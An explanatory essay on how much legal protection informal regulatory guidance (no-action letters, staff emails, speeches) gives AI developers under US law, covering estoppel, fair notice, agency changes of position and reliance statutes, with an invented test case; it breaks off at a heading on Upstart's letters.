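# The Legal Weight of Informal Regulatory Guidance Given to AI Developers

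## What informal guidance is and what it could do in law

Informal guidance is a regulator's statement of how it interprets the law or intends to use its powers, made without a binding decision or rule. It can be a signed letter about one company's product, a page on a website or a remark in a meeting. Tax authorities, financial regulators, competition authorities and data protection regulators all give it. Firms ask for it because it can be unclear how a general statute applies to their specific plans, and a wrong guess can lead to a fine. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have a further reason to ask, because legislatures wrote much of the law that applies to their products before anyone had such products in mind.

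A favorable answer from an official is clearly useful to an AI developer, but it is much less clear how much it will help if the regulator changes its mind or somebody gets hurt. That depends on who gave the answer, in what form and under which country's law, and on what the company wants to do with it.

Individual guidance is advice that an agency gives to one person or firm, in answer to a question, about how the law applies to something they plan to do, whereas general guidance is published for everybody. The fullest study of individual guidance is law professor Shalini Bhargava Ray's *Individualized Guidance in the Federal Bureaucracy* (2024), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a government body that studies how federal agencies work.

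### Guidance and its binding neighbours

In the US, a "legislative rule" has the force of law, and an agency usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments before adopting one. An agency can issue guidance more quickly because it doesn't have to take those steps. But it cannot punish a firm merely for departing from guidance; it has to show that the firm breached the underlying statute or rule.

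Informal guidance does not change the law, and no firm has to ask for it. A permit, by contrast, allows a firm to do something that a statute otherwise forbids, and the firm must have it before starting. A waiver similarly authorises in advance what would otherwise be a violation. Even a no-action letter, a form of guidance in which a regulator or its staff says it will not take or recommend enforcement action over described conduct, does not make illegal conduct legal.

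Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, issue both exemptive letters, which bind the whole Commission, and no-action letters, which bind only the staff who issued them. Under *§ 140.99 Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, staff may issue an exemptive letter only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated it to their division. The CFTC also warns readers to go by the staff's name for a letter, even if a publisher later calls it something else.

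A declaratory order is a formal ruling that a US agency can issue to "terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty", in the words of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. It binds both the agency and the firm, and a court can enforce it. Agencies have mostly neglected it, and Ray recounts that two earlier scholars, Burnele Powell in the 1980s and Emily Bremer in 2015, urged them to use it more. Powell complained that agencies were giving out provisional advice that the public could not depend on.

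Binding rulings are the hardest to tell from guidance, because they look like letters of advice. A taxpayer can pay the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) up to $38,000 for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, and the IRS then treats itself as bound by the ruling for that taxpayer and those facts. It can revoke a mistaken ruling, but does so retroactively only in "rare or unusual circumstances". In *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*, written for The Regulatory Review, Ray concludes that some individual guidance is binding and belongs with orders, though she began her research thinking that all of it was non-binding.

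A guidance document's title does not show whether the agency is bound by it. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an "advisory opinion" is the agency's formal position, which it must follow until it amends or revokes the opinion. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, staff write most "advisory opinions", and those staff opinions leave the Commission free to bring a case.

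### The main forms

| Form | Who signs | Written? | Whose facts? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Usually the staff of one division | Yes | The requester's, as it states them | Usually |
| Comfort letter | An official of a competition authority | Yes | Those of the firms in an arrangement | Varies |
| Hub advice | A regulator's innovation service | Usually | One firm's | Varies |
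| Informal steer | Any official, or nobody | Sometimes | One firm's or a whole industry's | Speeches yes, emails and meetings seldom |
| General guidance | The regulator as an institution | Yes | Nobody's in particular | Yes |

No-action letters are used mainly in finance. The US consumer finance regulator gave one to Upstart, a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers. The nearest equivalent in competition law is a comfort letter, in which the authority says it sees no reason to act against an arrangement on the facts given. Hub advice is a non-binding answer to a firm's questions from a regulator's innovation service, such as the AI and Digital Hub in Britain. An informal steer is a view that an official gives outside any set procedure, whether in a meeting, an email, a speech or a public statement.

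Regulators who advise a single firm mostly rely on what the firm tells them. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accept the facts in a request without investigating them. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division* describes a similar practice. Staff do not routinely verify what an applicant submits, and they decline questions that would need extensive testing or study to answer. Declining such questions would exclude many about whether an AI model is safe.

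Agencies differ in whether they publish their informal guidance. The SEC has a rule in the eCFR, *§ 200.81 Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters*, and securities lawyers search the published letters for signs of what the staff think. The FTC lists 387 staff opinions on its website. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, staff will email a reply to somebody who asks what a safety standard means for a particular product, but they do not publish these replies. A regulator can easily forget an unpublished answer, and competitors, journalists and injured people have no chance to object to it.

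### What Ray found

Between September 2023 and January 2024, Ray interviewed 32 people by phone or video and read what agencies had published about their procedures. Twenty-eight were current or former federal employees, and four represented regulated firms. She began with government members of the Conference and asked each person for further names, so the sample is not a cross-section. She could not interview current SEC staff, and she left out the people regulation protects because they do not usually ask for this kind of advice. Her study is therefore better evidence of how officials think about advice than of what happens to firms that rely on it.

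She sorted the advice into three tiers. Formal advice is written, follows a legally prescribed procedure and passes through the agency's leadership or senior lawyers. For example, the commissioners of the Federal Election Commission vote on its advisory opinions. Less formal advice has only some of these features. SEC and CFTC no-action letters belong in this tier because staff write them at their own discretion and the commissioners usually do not review them closely. Informal advice comes by email or phone, without a prescribed procedure, and ranges from views on how the law applies to particular facts to customer service.

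More formal guidance generally gives more protection, but there are exceptions. Any employer in a similar position can rely in good faith on an opinion letter from the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, whereas only the taxpayer who requested an IRS ruling can rely on it, and an SEC no-action letter does not protect against later enforcement. These examples roughly fit the tiers. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which polices workplace safety, sends its letters of interpretation up to the department's Solicitor, and Ray still doubts that the agency designed them for requesters to rely on. CFTC staff write "interpretative letters" with much less ceremony, and even third parties may rely on those. A firm therefore has to check each agency's statute, regulations and customs.

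### Four effects

When people ask whether guidance is "binding", they may mean any of four things.

One possible legal effect is a duty on the regulator to keep to what it said. The FDA has accepted such a duty in *§ 10.85 Advisory opinions* in the eCFR. While an advisory opinion stands, the FDA Commissioner may not recommend legal action against anyone who acted in line with it. The exception is "an immediate and significant danger to health", which only the Commissioner in person can invoke. Where no such rule exists, a US firm might argue estoppel, which stops a party going back on a statement that another party has reasonably relied on to its detriment. Ray notes that the Supreme Court has left very little room for that argument against the government, especially where the advice was oral. British and EU law have a separate doctrine, legitimate expectation, which can hold an authority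 to a clear assurance.

A defence protects a firm that relied on guidance while leaving the regulator free to change its position. The Wage and Hour Division can rescind an opinion letter at any time, but an employer who relied on the written letter in good faith before the rescission has a complete defence to claims about that period, even if a court later finds the division's reading of the law wrong. The FTC's rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, is narrower. The Commission will not proceed against a firm for acting in good faith on the Commission's own advice, provided that the firm disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when the Commission withdrew its approval. Advice from FTC staff carries no such protection. Guidance can also have the weaker effect of reducing a penalty. For example, a consistent run of IRS rulings can help taxpayers avoid penalties, even those who never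 asked for a ruling themselves.

Guidance may also give the firm a right to challenge its withdrawal in court. The challenge concerns how the regulator changed its mind, so a firm can win without gaining any immunity; the regulator may only have to reconsider and give better reasons. The legal scholar Blake Emerson argues that people can acquire interests in even non-binding guidance when they plan and invest around it, and that an agency must consider those interests before rescinding the policy. In the United States, these challenges face a practical obstacle because courts review only "final" agency action and have usually held that staff letters are too tentative to qualify. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit broke with that view in 2023, in *Clarke v. CFTC*, when it allowed a challenge to the withdrawal of a no-action letter. Ray worries that the CFTC could respond by no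 longer writing these letters, since no statute requires it to.

Habit can also protect a firm, when the regulator honours its word even though the law doesn't require it to. This may well be the most common kind of protection. Michael Asimow, who studied the practice for the Conference some fifty years before Ray, heard from officials that it was "almost unthinkable" for anyone to suffer for relying in good faith on staff advice. An FDA official, speaking of advice on the design of clinical trials, told Ray that "we generally expect to honor that advice". An official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, looking back on its regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme for trying out products), told Ray, "Once you say something, it's hard to change course". Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people to find out whether agencies treat their general guidance as rigid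 in practice. By Ray's account, he traced the rigidity mainly to a wish to be consistent, and seldom or never to bad faith.

The evidence for this habit comes overwhelmingly from the officials themselves, so it calls for some caution. Officials' attitudes also change with elections. When President Obama took office, the Wage and Hour Division had 17 opinion letters from the Bush years ready to post. It never sent them, and it issued no others of the kind for eight years. The Trump administration then released the old letters and wrote new ones. No assurance was broken, because nobody had relied on the unsent letters, but the episode suggests that a firm should not count on a custom continuing after the officials who follow it leave.

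### A test case

An invented example will help distinguish the four effects. A developer is about to release a powerful general-purpose AI model. It sends a regulator a description of the safety tests it has run, and an official replies by email that the tests "look sufficient". No procedure governs the reply, no senior colleague reviews it and nobody publishes it. The developer releases the model. Over the following months it retrains the model and connects it to new tools, but does not write to the regulator again. Two years after the email, the model contributes to serious harm.

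Exchanges of this sort have a long history outside AI. According to *§ 170.6 Opinion letters on food additive status* in the eCFR, the FDA spent years giving informal written opinions on the safety of substances meant for food. Under the FDA's present rule on advisory opinions, advice that an employee gives outside the formal procedure is only "the best judgment of that employee at that time" and does not commit the agency, even when the employee puts it in writing. The same would be true of the developer's email if the FDA were the regulator.

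The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the tests satisfy a legal duty, that one official found them thorough, or that the regulator had no further questions at the time. Only the first is a statement about the law, and the developer will find it hard to show that the official meant it.

Informal guidance may stop applying when an AI model changes. The FTC staff who write health care opinions warn that an opinion will probably become inoperative if the actual venture differs materially from its description. They have doctors' networks in mind, whose written plans may stay accurate for years. An AI developer can alter its product every few weeks, so an official's view may be out of date long before any harm occurs, without either side noticing.

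A right to contest the withdrawal of the email doesn't help the developer once the harm has happened, because nobody has withdrawn it. A stronger document might not have protected the developer either, since the FDA can depart from even a formal opinion when there is an immediate and significant danger to health. The regulator may still take the email into account when it sets a penalty. ACUS's *Individualized Guidance* (2024) advises agencies to consider reducing or waiving penalties for people who acted on guidance, even where they had no right to rely on it.

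## When US law holds a regulator to its word

A firm fined for following an official's advice will probably think first of estoppel. The argument is familiar in cases against private companies, but it has never succeeded against the US government in the Supreme Court. When American courts protect someone who trusted an official, they nearly always do so on other grounds, usually the constitutional limits on punishment or a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose.

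### Estoppel against the government

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984). To claim estoppel against any party, a litigant must show that the party made a definite misrepresentation and had reason to expect the litigant to rely on it. The litigant must also have relied on it reasonably and ended up worse off. Reliance is not reasonable if the litigant knew the truth or could have found it out with ordinary diligence. Against the government, a litigant must show something more, but the Court has never settled what. Many lower courts require "affirmative misconduct", meaning something worse than a careless mistake.

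The modern cases begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho applied for federal insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the county committee, the local agent of the government's crop insurer, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The committee told them that the whole crop qualified. Drought later destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The regulations had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, some weeks before the farmers applied, but the farmers did not know of the exclusion, and apparently neither did the committee.

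Five of the nine justices sided with the insurer. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agent, and he assumed that a private insurance company would have had to pay. But published regulations bind people whether or not they have read them, so anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is promising more than the law allows. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to study the Federal Register, because a farmer who tried "would never get time to plant any crops".

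The claimant in *Heckler* was in a better position to know the rules. It was a nonprofit that provided home health care under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, and it also held a federal job-training grant that covered the pay of some of its staff. It asked Travelers, an insurance company that handled Medicare payments for the government, whether it could also claim those salaries from Medicare, and a manager told it orally that it could. The nonprofit asked again several times and got the same oral answer. Over three years its annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. When Travelers finally referred the question to the government department in charge, the department gave the opposite answer, and Travelers demanded $71,480 back.

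The Supreme Court found that even a private party would not have been estopped on these facts. The nonprofit had lost only money that it should never have received, and it had been able to use that money in the meantime. Its reliance was also unreasonable, because it knew that Travelers was a go-between with no power to settle policy questions, and it never tried to get an answer from the department itself. Nor did it have the advice in writing. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that writing matters even where nobody suspects fraud, because an official who has to write advice down must think about it, and other people can then review and criticise it. The Court was reluctant to rule out estoppel against the government in every case, given citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result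 but complained that this passage would encourage claims that the Court's earlier decisions did not support.

Lower courts were encouraged to look for a suitable case, and one thought it had found one in the dispute that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a Navy welder who had retired because of poor eyesight, received a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much overtime pay he could earn without losing the annuity. The specialist described a rule that Congress had repealed four years earlier and gave him an official form that stated the same rule. Richmond took the extra work, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

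Unlike the nonprofit, Richmond had written advice, and he had done nothing wrong, but the Court still ruled against him. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only where a statute authorises it, so an official's mistake cannot create a right to payment that Congress has not granted. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted in passing that "we have reversed every finding of estoppel that we have reviewed". The Court also worried that if wrong advice could cost the government money, agencies would protect themselves by giving the public less advice. It again declined the government's request for a flat rule against estoppel.

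*209. Estoppel*, an archived entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's civil litigation manual, sets out how government lawyers read these cases. On their reading, private hardship does not stop the government from enforcing the law, oral advice cannot support an estoppel, and it does not matter whether one employee or a whole agency misbehaved. Claimants occasionally win in the lower courts. In *Watkins v. United States Army* (1989), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court stopped the Army from barring a soldier for being gay after it had knowingly and repeatedly re-enlisted him. The Army's deliberate official acts spanned more than a decade, which makes the case very different from one about a single mistaken answer.

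The developer whose safety tests "look sufficient" to an official has one advantage over Richmond, because it is resisting a penalty rather than seeking money from the Treasury, so the constitutional ground of *Richmond* would not apply. It also has the official's words in writing. But *Merrill* and *Heckler* would probably defeat it. An official who answers an email outside any procedure seldom has the power to decide for the agency what the law requires, and a company with lawyers can find that out. A court would want to know why the developer did not ask for a formal answer. The developer might point to what it spent on the launch, though a court could subtract what the model has earned since. There was also no misconduct, since the official was at worst hasty.

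### Criminal charges

A defendant in a criminal case has a much stronger argument. Courts call it "entrapment by estoppel", a misleading name because the defence rests on due process and doesn't require that anyone lured the defendant into the offence. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), witnesses before a state commission on "un-American" activities refused to answer questions after its chairman had indicated that they could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. An Ohio immunity statute had taken that privilege away, and the state convicted them of contempt. The Supreme Court would not let Ohio punish people for using a privilege that state officials had told them they had.

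In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police chief told the Reverend B. Elton Cox, the leader of a civil rights protest in Baton Rouge, that the demonstrators could stand across the street from the courthouse. Louisiana then prosecuted Cox for demonstrating "near" a courthouse. "Near" was vague enough that someone had to decide on the day what it covered, and the Court held that the police had done so. It did not suggest that the police could have waived the statute altogether. The advice in both cases was oral, which would have defeated a claim like the nonprofit's in *Heckler*.

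The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) applied the same principle to a company and its regulator. In August 1970 the company discharged iron, aluminium and other industrial waste into the Monongahela River without a permit, which was a crime under an 1899 statute. But the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had consistently read it as covering only waste that obstructed shipping, and its published regulations reflected that reading. The Supreme Court had rejected the narrow reading in 1966, yet the Corps kept to it when it revised its regulations in 1968. The trial judge refused to hear evidence that the company had relied on the regulations. A jury convicted the company on four counts, and it received the maximum fine of $2,500 on each.

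The justices agreed with the prosecution about what the statute meant but held that the company should have been allowed to prove that the Corps misled it. The company still had to persuade the trial court that it had relied on the regulations and that doing so was reasonable after the 1966 decision. Two justices would have upheld the conviction because they thought that decision had left no room for doubt.

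In its brief against Richmond, the U.S. Department of Justice offered an explanation for why the chemical company could use this defence when Richmond could not. It argued that if official misconduct would make it unconstitutional to enforce a statute, a court that refuses to enforce it is applying substantive law and does not need estoppel. Rehnquist had drawn much the same distinction in *Heckler*. In practical terms, Richmond wanted a benefit that Congress had denied him, while the chemical company wanted to avoid punishment for something its regulator had led it to think was legal.

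Lower courts have since turned these decisions into a fairly standard test. An official responsible for the law must have told the defendant that the conduct was legal, and the defendant must have reasonably relied on that statement. If prosecutors charged the developer with releasing its model unlawfully, the email's informality would therefore matter less than it does for estoppel, and its wording would matter more. Prosecutors would use the ambiguity of "sufficient" to argue that nobody had called the release lawful. The developer would have even more trouble showing that anyone had told it that running the retrained model was legal.

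### Fair notice in civil cases

Regulators mostly punish companies with civil penalties, and the corresponding protection against these is fair notice, the due-process rule that nobody may be punished for conduct if the law, as officially explained, gave no warning that it was prohibited. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, published guidance in 2001 that gave considerable weight to whether a programme dwelt on indecent material or included it only briefly. In 2004 it announced that a single swear word could break the law, then applied this stricter approach to programmes broadcast before the announcement. It fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of *NYPD Blue*.

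The Court set the FCC's orders aside without deciding whether the new policy was lawful. The FCC had pointed to an old statement suggesting that televised nudity might raise legal problems, but the justices thought an isolated, ambiguous remark could not support a fine of that size. Fox had not been fined for its broadcasts, but it also won, partly because the FCC could have used the finding against it in later cases.

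Lower courts had worked on the problem for longer. Ringgenberg (1999) found two conflicting lines of decisions in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. In the older line, judges let agencies apply new interpretations of unclear regulations retroactively if the public interest was strong enough, while in the newer line they overturned agency action when a firm had no fair warning.

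Ringgenberg's main example of the newer approach is *United States v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), a case about safety testing. The government's car-safety regulator wanted Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars that had failed its seat-belt test. The same design had passed Chrysler's own test because Chrysler placed a test block differently on the seat, and the regulation did not specify where the block should go. The court refused to order the recall. An AI regulator that required "adequate" testing and then penalised a developer for using the wrong method could face the same objection.

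Disagreement within a regulator can also help the firm. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine, in part because different sections of the agency had disagreed about what the rule meant. An official's informal view can therefore be evidence that the law was unclear, even though it binds nobody. This is probably the test-case developer's best argument. If the statute requires only "reasonable" testing, and someone at the regulator thought these tests were enough, the regulator will find it harder to argue that any competent company would have known they weren't. The argument is strongest for the original release, because the official had seen its test results.

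Drug companies had for decades treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay, and the Labor Department did not object until 2009, when it took the opposite view in briefs filed in private lawsuits. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the new view because doing so would have exposed the companies to potentially enormous liability for a practice the department had left alone. The justices then read the regulations themselves and found for the employer, five to four. The decision limits how much weight courts give an agency's surprise interpretation, but it does not create an immunity, because the court's own reading could have favored the employees.

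The Congressional Research Service's *Reliance on Treasury Department and IRS Tax Guidance* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes independently and owe no deference to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. Firms that dislike an agency's interpretation generally welcomed the decision. But a firm relying on a favorable interpretation now has less protection, because a judge may disagree with the official who gave it.

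*PHH v. CFPB* is the best precedent for a firm that relied on informal guidance, and the guidance in that case came from a different agency than the one that brought the charges. PHH, a mortgage lender, referred borrowers to mortgage insurers, and those insurers bought reinsurance from a PHH subsidiary. Federal law forbids kickbacks for such referrals but allows payment for services actually provided. In 1997 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which then enforced the law, told another lender in a letter that arrangements like this were acceptable if the insurers paid no more than the reinsurance was reasonably worth. Congress later transferred enforcement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took a stricter view. In 2015 the CFPB's director ordered PHH to give up $109 million, although an administrative judge had recommended about $6.4 million.

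A panel of the D.C. Circuit threw out the order in 2016. Judge Brett Kavanaugh compared the CFPB to a police officer who tells a pedestrian where to cross the road and then writes a ticket for jaywalking. The CFPB had argued that HUD's letter did not count as an official interpretation under the statute's reliance defence. The panel considered this irrelevant because due process protected PHH whether or not the statute did. The full court reheard the case to decide whether the CFPB's structure was constitutional, and in 2018 it reinstated the panel's ruling on the letter.

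Three features of the case limit its usefulness to AI developers. The panel also held that HUD had read the statute correctly, so PHH would have won the main legal point even without the letter. In the letter, HUD described a specific arrangement, gave a legal conclusion and stated the condition on which it depended, and a whole industry had organised itself accordingly. An email that calls some tests "sufficient" contains no legal conclusion and no condition that the developer could show it had met. The decision also did not completely clear PHH, because the panel sent the case back for the CFPB to determine whether the insurers had paid more than reasonable value. The CFPB dropped the case in 2018 without resolving that question.

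In June 2018 William Hinman, a senior SEC official, said in a speech that he did not regard current sales of the cryptocurrency ether as sales of securities. He gave the standard warning that the views were his own. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs, alleging that it had sold another cryptocurrency, XRP, as an unregistered security. Ripple pleaded lack of fair notice, citing the speech as evidence that the SEC had left the market confused. The SEC maintained that Hinman had spoken only for himself, but it also tried to withhold drafts of the speech as part of the agency's internal deliberations and legal advice. A magistrate judge called this hypocrisy and ordered the SEC to hand them over.

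Ripple obtained the drafts but lost its fair-notice argument. Judge Analisa Torres had allowed the defence to go forward in 2022. In 2023 she rejected it for Ripple's sales to institutions, worth about $729 million, because court decisions going back to 1946 had already explained clearly enough what an investment contract was. She also said the SEC had no duty to warn each potential violator or industry. Ripple won on its sales through public exchanges only because she held that those were not securities transactions. She later imposed a $125 million penalty. Both sides abandoned their appeals in 2025, so no higher court has considered the speech's legal weight.

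The litigation suggests that an official's speech can be relevant evidence about notice, but that it will not help much where case law already answers the question. Ripple's argument was also weaker because Hinman was talking about somebody else's product, while the test-case developer's email concerns its own model. Few courts have decided what an AI company must do to test a model, so a judge would also have less case law of the kind that defeated Ripple.

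### When an agency changes its position

A regulator may also change its position before anyone is harmed. A firm can then argue that the agency acted "arbitrarily", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids, because it did not deal honestly with its earlier position. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department had treated service advisors at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay since a 1978 opinion letter. It reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation. Dealers had based their pay arrangements on the exemption for decades. The Supreme Court held that the department owed them better reasons than it had given, and therefore refused to defer to the new rule.

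In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court applied the same approach to a policy that expressly conferred no rights. The policy protected from deportation, for renewable two-year periods, some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. When the Department of Homeland Security ended it in 2017, the government argued that nobody could legitimately have relied on a temporary programme with such a disclaimer. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the disclaimer might well reduce the weight of people's reliance, but that the department still had to consider that reliance. The ruling is useful to firms because regulators attach disclaimers to nearly all informal guidance, though the department remained free to end the policy after proper consideration.

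*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) is the closest the U.S. Supreme Court has come recently to deciding what an agency owes people who followed its informal guidance, though firms had hoped for more from it. Makers of electronic cigarettes needed FDA approval to keep selling their products. Before the September 2020 application deadline, the FDA issued documents and presentations about what it wanted to see. Officials indicated that applicants might not need long clinical studies, and described companies' plans for keeping their marketing away from children as "critical". More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products. The FDA then rejected huge numbers of flavoured products, chiefly for lack of strong scientific evidence, and "for the sake of efficiency" did not evaluate the marketing plans of the two companies in the case.

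The Fifth Circuit accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that "an agency should not mislead regulated entities", and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing position. If it did, the agency must show that it knew it was changing, give good reasons, though not necessarily better ones than before, and take account of serious reliance on the old position.

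The companies mostly failed at the first step. Alito went through the FDA's statements closely and found no commitment to accept any particular kind of study. At a public meeting in 2018, for example, an official listed several types of evidence that might be enough and said that some new product testing was likely "in most situations." Alito acknowledged that companies may well have come away expecting an easier standard, but said the FDA had never promised one. This outcome is awkward for firms, because officials are usually careful to keep informal advice vague, which makes it harder to prove that they later changed course.

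The Court also rejected the companies' argument that the FDA's 2020 statement of its enforcement priorities, which concentrated on cartridge-based devices, amounted to a safe harbour for other kinds. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights the Court's remark that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". The remark may not apply to every no-action letter, because the FDA had published general priorities and had made no promise to a named firm. But no-action letters also concern enforcement discretion, so a government lawyer would certainly cite the remark.

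The FDA did not contest the finding that it had erred by not reading the marketing plans, but argued that reading them would have made no difference. The justices sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit, saying the lower court had used too strict a test for deciding when an agency's mistake is harmless. So even a firm that proves an agency broke its word may get nothing if the agency would have reached the same decision anyway.

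Two footnotes limit what the case settled. In one, the Court only assumed that the test applies to non-binding guidance, since neither side had disputed it. Alito noted that the policy in *Regents* was different because it set up a standard review process that worked rather like deciding individual cases. In the other footnote, the Court declined to consider whether the FDA had violated due process by giving unclear notice before it effectively put the companies out of business, so other firms can still make that argument.

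Suppose the regulator in the test case had written to the developer a year after the release, before anyone was hurt, and demanded stricter tests. The developer would first have to persuade a court that one official's email was the agency's position, and then that "look sufficient" was definite enough for the new demand to contradict it. After *Wages*, both seem unlikely. Even if the developer succeeded on both, the regulator could explain that models had become more capable or that better tests now existed, which are the kind of "good reasons" the Court accepts.

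### Statutes that make reliance a defence

Congress can simply decide that people who follow official advice are safe, and in a few fields it has. The conditions differ.

| Statute | Whose statement counts | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 U.S.C. 259 (minimum wage and overtime) | The head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, in writing; or the division's established practice or enforcement policy towards a class of employers | Any employer who conformed to it and relied on it in good faith |
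| 15 U.S.C. 1640(f) (disclosure to borrowers) | The CFPB, or an official whom it has authorised to issue interpretations or approvals | Anyone who conformed to it in good faith |
| 15 U.S.C. 1691e(e) (discrimination in lending) | The CFPB, through official interpretations, or an official whom it has authorised | Anyone who conformed to it in good faith |
| 52 U.S.C. 30108(c) (campaign finance) | The Federal Election Commission, in a formal advisory opinion | Anyone involved in the activity described, or in one that does not differ from it in any material way |

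Like the wage defence, the lending defences survive a later ruling that the official interpretation was wrong. The Idaho farmers in *Merrill* got nothing in that situation. All three defences also work against private plaintiffs, so an employee or a borrower cannot recover for the period in which the firm was following the guidance. In effect, Congress shifted the losses from the government's mistakes from firms to the people those laws protect. The campaign finance statute, which Ray cites as an example of advice that works as a shield, is narrower in one way, since it protects people from sanctions under the election laws. The wage statute is the broadest, because an employer can rely on a settled enforcement policy as well as a document. That comes close to giving a regulator's usual practice legal force, though the employer still has to prove what the policy was.

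In all of these laws, Congress specified who must give the advice. The Wage and Hour defence does not cover a letter from a field office. The two lending statutes cover staff advice only when the staff member has authority to give it and follows the CFPB's procedure. Tax law is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service, taxpayers can generally rely on guidance that the IRS publishes in its official bulletin, but not on its forms, instructions and similar publications. It adds that the government often uses guidance outside the bulletin for urgent questions.

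Congress can also choose a weaker protection. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, a company can ask the Attorney General whether a planned deal fits the Justice Department's enforcement policy. A favourable opinion creates only a presumption that the deal is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut with evidence.

The lending statutes already matter to companies that use AI to decide who gets credit, but they do not protect a developer whose general-purpose model has contributed to an accident. Even if a similar statute governed the developer's tests, the email would not meet its conditions, because the official had no authority to issue interpretations and followed no procedure. The campaign finance law is the strictest about this. It bars the Federal Election Commission and its employees from giving advisory opinions except through the statutory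 procedure, under which the Commission normally has 60 days to reply.

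## No-action letters and the one given to an AI lender

The lending statutes protect a firm that follows an official interpretation or approval. Most no-action letters contain neither, and the officials who sign them often decline to say whether the firm's plan is legal. Financial firms have still relied on such letters when launching products. In 2017 the CFPB gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, a California company whose AI model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what price.

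### How the SEC and CFTC write letters

To request a no-action letter from the SEC, a firm's lawyer writes to the division that handles the rule in question. Instructions from 1980 require the lawyer to name the company, keep to its particular situation, and explain why there is a legal problem and what the answer should be. The applicant therefore supplies both the facts and the initial legal argument. A staff lawyer prepares a reply, and more senior lawyers review it. A firm that expects a refusal can withdraw its request, so the published letters probably make the staff look more willing to grant requests than they are.

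In some no-action letters, the staff explain how they interpret the law, which helps other firms. In others, they avoid agreeing with the lawyer's analysis, so a competitor learns only that the staff were willing to take no action against that particular company.

A CFTC rule governs requests for no-action letters. Someone who knows the facts must certify that they are true and complete, and the firm must promise to tell the staff promptly if anything changes before the reply arrives. The staff normally consider only planned activities, and only the person for whom they write a no-action letter may rely on it.

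The staff can regulate quite closely through the conditions they attach. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists several letters from 2025 that excused exchanges from rules on reporting swap data, and together they look much like a rule that the staff are revising one company at a time. In December the staff gave this relief to Aristotle Exchange on condition that no participant cleared trades through an outside clearing firm. The same day they removed a comparable restriction from the relief they had given another exchange, MIAXdx. They had lifted a similar one for Kalshi, a large prediction market, in January.

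Neither commission has to follow its staff's letters, but lawyers treat them as something close to law. William Lockhart, a law professor who studied the SEC's letters in 1972, called them a "discretionary administrative clearance". The phrase fits because a case normally starts with a recommendation from the same staff who promise not to make one. The commissioners could still sue, but they would have to disregard their own staff. Some judges have also relied on the letters. By 1998 this was common enough that Donna Nagy, another law professor, proposed a framework for deciding when courts should defer to the staff's interpretations.

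Parrillo's interviews suggest a further reason. He found that firms follow guidance most closely when they need an agency's approval or deal with the agency constantly. Fund managers and brokers do both, so they will not want to quarrel with officials whose help they may need later.

The staff can withdraw a letter as informally as they wrote it. In two letters from 2004, SEC staff explained how investment advisers could use the recommendations of proxy advisory firms, which advise shareholders on how to vote, without breaking rules on conflicts of interest. Advisers organised their voting around those letters for 14 years. In September 2018 the staff withdrew both in a short public statement that took effect the same day.

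### Upstart's two letters

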